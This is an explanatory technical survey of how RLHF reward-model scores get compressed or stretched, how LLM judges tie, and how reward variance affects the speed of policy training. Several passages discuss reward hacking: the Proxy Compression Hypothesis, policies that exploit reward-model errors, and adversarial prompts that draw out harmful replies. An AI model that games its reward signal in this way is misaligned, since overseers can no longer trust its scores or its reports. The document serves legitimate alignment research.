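The fitted gap between two answers' scores is the log odds of the vote, so disagreement narrows it. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the gap is 0.405, however much better A is. Careless mistakes also limit every gap. If raters pick the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time, the strongest preference in the data is 90%, and a flawless answer can score only 2.2 above gibberish. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, 84% of labelers would choose the majority's answer, giving a gap of 1.65.

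Suppose raters split 60-40 in favor of answer A, which explains its arithmetic, over answer B, which doesn't. Every rater might find A slightly better but judge unreliably, choosing B 40% of the time if asked repeatedly. Alternatively, 60 of every 100 raters might always want the arithmetic explained, while the other 40 never do. An assistant that explains its arithmetic suits everyone a little better in the first case, but annoys 40 people in 100 every time in the second. The fitted reward gap is 0.405 in both cases. Telling them apart would take repeated votes from the same people, which a dataset with one anonymous vote per pair doesn't provide.

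Noise in raters' judgement mainly shrinks the gaps between scores. If careful raters choose the better answer 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2. Raters whose judgement is twice as noisy would choose it 75% of the time, and the gap would shrink to 1.1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the scores stay in the correct order if the noise averages zero and affects every answer in the same way.

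Differences in taste can also change the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. In their example, an assistant advises students on university applications, and most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. With invented numbers, suppose that including this information makes an answer worth 1 unit less to each of 80 well-off students and 20 units more to each of 20 poorer students. Including it adds 3.2 units of value per student on average, but 80% of the votes go against it, so the answer that includes it scores 1.39 lower.

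With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the scores provably rank answers by Borda count, the average share of votes each answer wins against the alternatives. This ranking can contradict a direct majority. Suppose 51% of people prefer poem X to poem Y, 55% prefer X to Z, and 95% prefer Y to Z. X wins both its contests, but Y has the higher Borda count because it beats Z so heavily. The best-fitting scores are 1.40 for Y, 0.84 for X and 0 for Z. They imply that 64% of people prefer Y to X, when only 49% do, and that 80% prefer Y to Z, when 95% do. No method can recover the average value of answers from such votes in every case, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

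The researchers tested for hidden context in Anthropic's comparisons, where one set of raters chose the more helpful answer and another set the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets is not told which instruction applied to each pair. Their method predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's value instead of a single score, and uses these to estimate how much of the variation in value the text of the answer accounts for. That share was 89% for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% for both together. A variant of the method gave 63%, 53% and 41%. Both versions gave a lower share for the combined data than for either set alone, but they differ so much on the same data that the level of any one figure means little.

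The hidden instruction also changed which answers scored higher. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness alone and 25% for one trained on both. The variant did so 32% of the time when each answer was scored by the average of its predicted range, and 13% when it was scored by the bottom 1%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The researchers knew about this conflict in advance, so finding groups of raters that nobody had thought of would be a harder test.

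Researchers disagree about how much users lose overall. Earlier theoretical work found that the best achievable average value can exceed what RLHF delivers by a factor that grows exponentially as people's choices follow their values more closely. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reanalyse the problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for the case where developers clip the rewards, and conclude that RLHF is a "decent" way of serving users' average interests.

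### Easy pairs and look-alike pairs

The choice of pairs can also compress scores. A comparison's weight in training is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.01 at a gap of 4.6, so a pair with that gap has almost no further influence.

Suppose that every training comparison on arithmetic questions pairs a plausible answer with an evasive one, such as B ("30 euros") with D ("That depends on the shop") for the coat. A reward model could order all of these pairs by checking whether the answer contains a price. Once the score gaps reach 4.6, the model has almost stopped learning, and no comparison has taught it to score 30 euros above 15. It would give B and the wrong answer C about the same score, even though its accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind would be perfect.

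*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the shrinking weight as a form of hard-example mining, because pairs with similar scores come to dominate training. Pairs in the wrong order get even larger weights, up to 1. But this weighting only helps if the data contain close pairs, and even then those pairs may have little effect.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show why. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes the score as w·h + b. For that layer, the size of the update from one pair is exactly

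(1 − σ(gap)) × distance between the two answers' h.

The update to the rest of the network is at most a constant times the same product, provided that the network is smooth enough. So if two pairs have the same gap but the answers in one are a tenth as far apart, that pair's update to the last layer is a tenth as large. The gap equals w·(h₁ − h₂), so it can't exceed the length of w times the distance between h₁ and h₂, and answers that the network represents almost identically must get almost the same score.

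The problem is worst where a single wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. On RewardBench, a correct solution and a subtly wrong one had very similar representations, and reasoning pairs produced the smallest updates of any category. The representations in safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful reply, were much further apart.

To test whether distance was the cause, Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the ratio of its distance to a running average. They used two small base models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points (from 75.4% to 80.7% in one case), while overall accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. In one of the four settings, accuracy on chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8%. The experiment supports their explanation, although it measured the order of the scores, not their spread. The gain was also only 1.1 points on RM-Bench,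 which targets subtle differences.

### Why gaps keep growing

When a reward model scores the preferred answer in a pair higher, the loss −ln σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches zero. A model that orders every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by doubling all its scores, so no set of scores minimizes the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores for this reason.

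With 100 votes on the coat, the 40 votes for B would keep the gap at 0.405. But each comparison in Bai and colleagues' data came from a single crowdworker, so every pair looks unanimous. A large enough network could memorise the votes and widen each gap as far as possible. Disagreement between votes on similar pairs normally prevents this, because the network scores those pairs in similar ways. This effect weakens as the network memorises more.

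The range of the scores then depends on when training stops and on any penalty that the developers apply. For a single unanimous pair with the penalty (λ/2)(r₁² + r₂²), the best gap is the one at which 1 − σ(gap) = λ × gap / 2:

| Penalty weight λ | Fitted gap | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 99.7% |

The vote is the same in every row, and only the developers' choice of λ differs.

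Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the stretching to the representation h. Since the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, a network can widen the gaps between scores by making those numbers larger for some answers than for others. They found that the length of h came to vary widely, and they consider this the main reason reward models do well on familiar data but worse on new prompts and on answers from new models. To discourage extreme scores, they add a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each training batch close to zero.

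The penalty raised accuracy on complex RM-Bench tasks by more than 5%. It also made the answers of policies trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models 40% shorter and raised their win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chatbot answers, by 7%. Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty on a 2-billion-parameter model and found no benefit. Average accuracy was 72.2% with the penalty and 72.3% without it. The experiments used different model sizes and data, so it is unclear why the results differed.

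The same reward model can keep widening the score gap in easy pairs while the scores of answers that look alike stay bunched together.

### Training on full rankings

A ranking, such as those from Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, gives the order of the answers but not how far apart their scores should be. If the reward model can reproduce every ranking in its training data, the loss function determines the gaps between scores and makes them the same for every prompt, which is known as reward collapse.

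Take four answers, ranked from best to worst, and suppose that their scores must lie between −0.8 and 2.6, as they did for the coat. The loss is the sum of −ln σ(gap) over the six pairs. This formula contains the ranks but nothing about the prompt or the text of the answers, so the scores that minimise it are always 2.6, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.8. Four almost equally good poems would get the same scores as two right prices and two wrong answers. The table compares these scores with the ones that matched the votes on the coat, and with the results of two other loss functions:

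| Source of the scores | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on each coat pair | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Ranking, usual loss | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Ranking, loss of −gap | 2.6 | 2.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Ranking, loss of 1/gap | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

With the usual loss, the scores imply that 73% of people prefer A to B and 81% prefer B to C. The actual figures are 60% and 90%, so collapse has stretched the small gap between A and B and compressed the large gap between B and C.

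The argument assumes that the model fits every ranking perfectly, that each prompt has the same number of answers, and that the same limit on scores applies throughout. Stopping training early or training on rankings that contradict one another would weaken the effect.

The proposed remedy is a prompt-aware loss, which varies the formula by type of prompt. A loss of −gap pushes the answers into two groups, which suits questions with right and wrong answers. A loss of 1/gap penalises small gaps heavily and spaces the answers almost evenly, which suits poems. In experiments, prompt-aware losses have significantly reduced the collapse. But someone has to classify the prompts, and the distances still depend on the type of prompt, not the particular answers. If three of the four coat answers had been right, a loss of −gap would still have put one of them in the same group as the wrong one.

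### Offsets between prompts

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry training loss. Hong and colleagues describe a reward model as many Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt, that share a single network. The position of each prompt's scores on the common scale is a by-product of how that network learned to tell answers apart.

The shifts can be large. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's published recipe for training a language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the chosen and rejected answers in three public datasets. One of these was HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected.

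| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen, average score | Rejected, average score | Gap | Average length in tokens (chosen / rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 / 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 / 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 / 73 |

The average rejected answer from Arena scores 16.3 points more than the average chosen answer from HH-RLHF. Between two answers to the same prompt, that gap would imply odds of about 12 million to one in favor of the Arena answer. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these scores, because the scores have no common zero point. Some of the difference may still be real, since the HH-RLHF answers came from much older models, and some may come from a tendency to score long answers higher. The averages don't show how much of the gap comes from these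 influences and how much from an arbitrary shift.

The gaps look stretched too. A gap of 4.18 implies that 98.5% of people prefer the chosen answer, but Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A few very large gaps could explain part of this. A wide average gap also didn't make a dataset good for training. HelpSteer3 had the widest, but the reward model could not reliably score the policy's answers to HelpSteer3 prompts, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

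Offsets can also hide compression. When researchers pool the scores from many prompts that have the same number of answers,

variance of all scores = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' average scores.

If two prompts each have the coat's four scores divided by ten, the variance within each prompt is 0.021, counting each answer once. Adding 6 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 6 from every score for the other makes the pooled standard deviation 6.0, but the standard deviation within each prompt is still only 0.14. In a histogram of all the scores, the reward model would appear to use a wide range, but no two answers to the same prompt differ by more than 0.34.

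The *Rufus-Air* averages show a similar imbalance. If every answer had its group's average score and the datasets were equally large, 91% of the variance would lie between datasets and 9% between chosen and rejected answers. Measuring how well a reward model separates answers therefore requires computing the spread for each prompt separately.

An arbitrary zero can cause trouble in training if a rule depends on it. To discourage long-windedness, Chang and colleagues reduced the score of an over-long answer only if that score was positive. The rule could penalise an over-long answer to one prompt but not an equally long answer to another, because the first prompt's scores are higher overall. They used GRPO, which removes this offset by subtracting each group's mean, but only after the rule has been applied.

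### Judges whose marks cluster

Instead of training a reward model, developers can also ask a language model to score each answer, for example from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The scores tend to fall on a few values. In tests described in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. With four answers to choose from, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice between the tied answers was effectively random.

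*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) shows that ties result from a narrow range combined with coarse steps. Suppose that true quality runs from 0 to 10 and a judge compresses it into marks from 7 to 9, in steps of 0.1. Each step then covers half a point of true quality, so smaller differences can disappear, and multiplying the marks cannot separate two answers that both received an 8. A narrow range does less damage if a reward model outputs precise decimals, because multiplying every score by ten restores the spread.

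Judges differ in how often they tie and in how well they separate the remaining pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared marks from 1 to 5 with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher mark in 50.1% of pairs, and a higher or equal mark in 92.6%. It therefore tied on 42.5% of pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on 87% of the rest. For InternLM2.5 20B, the figures were 16.9% and 85.9%, so it tied on 69% of pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on only 55% of the rest. Ties were therefore not its only weakness.

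Some of the lost information can be recovered from the judge's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible mark, but usually only the most likely mark is kept. *TrustJudge* (2025) instead averages all the marks, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, while another has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

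Showing the judge both answers at once also helps. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 almost always chose one of the two, and its choices recovered distinctions that were lost when it scored each answer separately. According to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, this suggests that many of the ties came from coarse scoring rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

Some judges spread their marks more widely. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had language models mark solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models gave marks concentrated near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on rating coherence with a five-point scale; 13 used all five points and the other 12 used four. These counts rule out the most extreme clustering, but a judge that uses all five points can still give most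 answers a 4.

More generally, judges' marks tend to rise less than human marks do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judges with human ratings in 1,548 cases from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. For each extra point in the human rating, the judges' marks rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Noise in the human ratings lowers these figures somewhat, but the marks of a judge as noisy as one human rater would still have risen by more than 0.50 points.

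### Reducing many aims to one number

Compression has another meaning in work on reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. In their account, true quality depends on many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward model, a judge or an automatic test reduces them to one number, so it gives the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might get the same score. They hypothesise that reward hacking results from this loss of information, combined with strong optimisation and with the way policies and their evaluators adapt to each other.

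This loss doesn't depend on how wide the score range is. If a valid proof and a fabricated one both score 8 on a scale from −20 to 20, multiplying every score by ten gives them both 80. The coat scores divided by ten lie close together but still distinguish all four answers. Anthropic's combined data are an example of what Wang and colleagues mean. A reward model trained on them has to express both helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a helpful but harmful reply can score as well as a safe but unhelpful one, however widely the scores are spread overall.

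The hypothesis comes from a survey that uses it to organise earlier findings but does not test it in a new experiment. How widely scores spread would not be evidence for or against it.

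## How small score differences slow learning

A policy learns from the gaps between the scores of its own answers, so compressed scores can slow its training even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton worked out how large this effect is, first by proof and then by training language models. (Best-of-N avoids the problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.)

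### Reward variance and the gradient

For one prompt, write V for the average score of the policy's answers. Reward variance is

variance = average of (r(y) − V)² over answers y drawn from the policy.

The variance of the scores also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers, which is why it measures separation. Each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy gives it. For the coat question, the variance is 1.62 with the starting policy, which gives all four answers fairly often. With the same reward model, a policy that gave only A (60% of the time) and B (40%) would have a variance of 0.038, because the much lower scores of C and D would no longer count. The variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and it changes during training.

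To see how variance limits learning, take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable number θ(y) for each answer:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / (sum of exp(θ(z)) over all answers z).

Raising θ(k) a little makes answer k more likely and every other answer less likely. The average score changes at the rate

dV/dθ(k) = π(k)r(k) − π(k) × (sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers y) = π(k) × (r(k) − V).

The gradient for each answer is its probability times the difference between its score, r(y), and the mean score. With a KL penalty, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) replaces r(y) throughout. The logarithm is zero when training begins.

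Suppose the policy gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51.

| | Scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Scores 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each answer | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | −0.0033, 0, 0.0033 |
| Reward variance | 0.06 | 0.000067 |
| Probability of the best answer after one step of size 1 | 36.7% | 33.4% |

The second gradient is 30 times smaller, and the variance is 900 times smaller because it squares the gaps. With very small steps and no KL penalty, the policy would go through exactly the same changes in both cases, but would take 30 times as long with the second reward model. The relationship is less simple for other scores, but for this kind of policy, the absolute values of the gradient's entries always add up to at most the square root of the variance.

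### Three theorems about learning speed

A real language model writes one token at a time and uses the same parameters for every answer, so the simple formula doesn't apply directly. Razin and colleagues prove a weaker limit that does. Let t be the training time needed to raise the policy's average quality on some prompt by an amount γ. Then

t ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

The variance is measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. C depends on γ, β, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. "Quality" can mean either the score or true quality, so low variance delays improvement in both. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

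The cube root comes from splitting the answers into two groups. Answers that score within c of the mean add at most an amount proportional to c to the gradient. Answers further from the mean can each add more, but their total probability is at most variance/c², by Chebyshev's inequality. Setting c in proportion to the cube root of the variance balances the two contributions, so the gradient is at most a constant times that cube root. The proof must also show that a small gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

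A stronger limit has been proved for the simple policy with one number per answer, with the square root of the variance in place of the cube root. With the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the minimum time it gives for raising the average by 0.1 is 0.4 units, counting a step of size 1 as one unit, but the actual time is about 5 units.

The second theorem concerns accuracy. For any starting policy and any number T, however large, there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but needs a time of at least a constant times T to produce the desired gain. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but needs at most

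constant / (starting probability of one particular good answer),

provided that β is small enough. The accurate model keeps all its scores in the right order but within 1/T of each other. The inaccurate one gives the good answer the top score and ranks the others wrongly, far below it. With 1,000 possible answers it could be right on as few as 0.2% of pairs, yet the policy improves quickly because it only has to learn to give that one answer.

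Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so accurate models don't necessarily train policies more slowly. The theorem also assumes that scores stay between −1 and 1. Without that limit, a developer could speed up training with the slow model by multiplying its scores by T. But even when a perfectly accurate model's scores cover a wide range, they can be nearly equal for everything the policy is likely to write, with a much higher score only for something it almost never writes.

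According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose A and B are equally good answers. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and every other answer −1, while another does the same for B. If the policy gives the favoured answer with probability p, the variance of the scores is 4p(1 − p). For a policy that gives A half the time and B once in a million, the variance is 1 with the first reward model and 0.000004 with the second. This policy therefore learns quickly with the first and hardly at all with the second. The reverse is true for a policy that gives B half the time and A once in a million.

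All three proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the second and third apply only to policies with one number per answer. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so the researchers also needed experiments.

### The experiments

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used ArmoRM to measure true quality. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes ready-made answers. They used 80% of the data to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

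Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs were on-policy, meaning that Pythia wrote both answers. It did so for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and UltraFeedback supplied the remaining pairs. ArmoRM labelled the better answer in each pair. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It ranked every pair correctly but gave the two answers nearly equal scores on those prompts.

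The researchers put the reward models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. Because the total variance is then 1, the average reward variance is roughly the share of the variation in scores that lies within prompts rather than between them.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
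|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, unchanged | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

As the share of on-policy pairs fell, reward variance halved and accuracy on Pythia's own answers dropped, while accuracy on the ready-made answers mostly rose. A benchmark of ready-made answers would have ranked the reward model trained without on-policy pairs first among the five. But reward models that did well on ready-made answers and badly on the policy's own answers were poor for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

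The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other sampled answers to the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, set β to 0.05 and ran each experiment three times. Training with the compressed version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs, some imperfect reward models even produced better results than the unchanged ArmoRM, although success was measured by ArmoRM's own score. About three-quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help a policy choose among answers to the same prompt.

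After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on Pythia's own answers had a correlation of −0.283. The best predictor, at 0.940, was an average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B and several changes to the set-up:

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training score | Variance and gain in true quality | On-policy accuracy and gain in true quality | Variance plus accuracy and gain in true quality |
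|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true quality | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Each correlation rests on only six reward models. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, but the correlation between variance and true quality in the main experiment is 0.714. The compressed ArmoRM also strongly affects the results because it combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, which lowers the correlation for accuracy and raises the one for variance. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement, and that the relationship depends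 on which reward models are compared.

The correlations with the training score are the strongest, but they are partly arithmetic. If two policies shift equally from worse answers to better ones, the average score rises more for the policy whose reward model puts wider gaps between answers. True quality is a fairer test because it has the same units for every reward model. Variance alone predicted true quality well only in the main experiment, but variance combined with accuracy did so in four of the five. The exception was the experiment whose policy had already been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, where the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, which left little difference to explain.

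The advantage of high variance is also temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under ArmoRM, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with the accurate reward models usually reached the same true quality with less KL divergence. The choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long a developer plans to train.

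To test the third theorem, the researchers used four public reward models to train several policies for two epochs. The table gives the gain in true quality for three of them:

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

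A different reward model produced the largest gain in true quality for each policy, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to separate. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest score variance with all three policies and produced the largest gains in training score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and it never produced the largest gain in true quality. High variance speeds up learning of whatever raises the score, including differences unrelated to quality.

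### Scale and separation

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100 but doesn't make the reward model any better at telling answers apart. A small variance may or may not do harm, depending on which other quantities are also small.

One comparison is with the KL penalty. Dividing all scores by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by ten, because the training objective becomes

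average score/10 − β × KL = (average score − 10β × KL) / 10.

Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often, their score gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The best policy gives the better answer σ(1/0.5) = 88% of the time. If the scores are divided by ten, this falls to σ(0.1/0.5) = 55%. Uniform compression therefore changes the policy that training converges to as well as the speed of learning. Longer training can't restore the 88%, but dividing β by ten as well does.

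If β is zero, uniform compression affects only the speed of learning, and in practice it may not affect even that. Razin and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If every reward is ten times smaller, the gradients and this running measure shrink together, so the updates stay about the same size.

Uneven compression is harder to repair. In the compressed version of ArmoRM, the score gaps on half of the prompts were a thousand times smaller than they should have been, so the policy learns almost entirely from the other half. No single value of β suits both halves, and Adam doesn't help because it combines gradients from all the prompts.

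Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured how gradients vary with reward variance in language models trained to act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and computed the gradient from each part of the objective separately. The gradient from the reward rose steadily with the variance, while the gradients from the KL penalty and from a bonus for varied output were about the same in all six groups. On low-variance prompts, the penalty and bonus therefore made up most of the update, and they push every answer in much the same way regardless of the prompt.

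They argue that this leads to what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the task. To test this, they ranked the prompts by variance at each training step and updated the policy only on the top ones, which together made up a set share of the total variance. Performance improved in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. The experiment supports a link between low variance and poor learning, but dropping low-variance prompts also removes any noise in their scores.

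Multiplying the rewards widens the gaps between scores, but it also amplifies noise. Razin and colleagues warn that when reward variance is low, chance differences between the few sampled answers may dominate the estimated gradient. In their preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards did not change the overall pattern.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides score differences by each group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. The scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The division would also largely correct for a reward model whose scores were a thousand times too small on half of the prompts. However, many programs add a small constant to the denominator, and once the standard deviation has shrunk to the size of that constant, the advantages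 are only half as large as they should be.

The division also changes how much each prompt matters. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, shows that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total no matter how close the scores are. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would give each group a weight proportional to its variance. The two sets of three scores above would then have weights in a ratio of 900 to 1, while GRPO weights them equally.

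Equal weights are a problem if the scores contain errors. Suppose that a reward model's errors on three answers are +0.02, −0.02 and +0.01, whatever their true quality:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, prompt 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Score minus mean | −0.283 | −0.023 | 0.307 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.27 |
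| True quality, prompt 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Score | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Score minus mean | 0.007 | −0.023 | 0.017 |
| GRPO advantage | 0.39 | −1.37 | 0.98 |

The errors hardly matter on the first prompt, but on the second they rank the worst answer above the middle one, so training makes the worst answer more likely. The division increases this mistaken push about 59-fold, from 0.007 to 0.39, and makes the second prompt count as much as the first.

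Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put this in a formula. If each score is true quality plus an independent error, the variance of the scores is about the variance of true quality plus the variance of the errors. GRPO scales the total to 1, so the share of the signal that consists of error is

error variance / (variance of true quality + error variance).

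With errors as large as those in the table, the share is about 0.5% on the first prompt and 81% on the second. Whether the division helps therefore depends on why the scores are close together. If the reward model has shrunk real differences and its own errors by the same factor, dividing restores the real differences without making the errors relatively larger. If the answers are about equally good, or the reward model can't distinguish between them, the division mostly magnifies error. GRPO treats both cases alike because the standard deviation is small in each.

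*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives an extreme case in which seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth then gets an advantage of 2.47, and the others get −0.35. The advantages would be the same if the eighth were the only correct answer.

The problem is much smaller when a program marks each answer right or wrong. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.51. With a reward model's decimal scores, this factor has no such limit.

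The usual argument for dividing by the standard deviation, given in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), is that it makes training more stable by keeping prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the update. Not all variants of GRPO divide. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

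### Training without the division

Li and colleagues tested the effect with a learned reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, with eight answers per prompt and scores from Athene-RM-8B. Other language models judged the results:

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
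| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Number of distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The policy trained without the division did better on all three measures, although the error ranges for the two creative writing results overlap. Li and colleagues also tried two rewards that combined quality with diversity. Dropping the division improved the AlpacaEval results for both, but slightly lowered the creative writing result for one, from 69.7% to 68.8%. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as the formula predicts for rewards without error.

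*Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a 2025 comparison of training methods for reasoning, found a similar contrast within reasoning tasks. On easy problems, the policy soon gave very consistent answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly. Dividing by it then made the updates too large, and training was more stable without the division. When the rewards stayed more spread out, dividing made little difference. Right-or-wrong rewards can cause these overly large updates because the experiment used one standard deviation for the whole batch, which can shrink much further than that of a group of eight answers that includes both right and wrong ones.

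*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) examines the same step in PPO, where many programs rescale the advantages across each batch. As the policy came close to solving the training problems, the true advantages became small, but the rescaled ones kept growing. Removing the rescaling left the training reward about the same and improved results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used for validation. The policy trained with rescaling had apparently been fitting noise in problems it could already solve.

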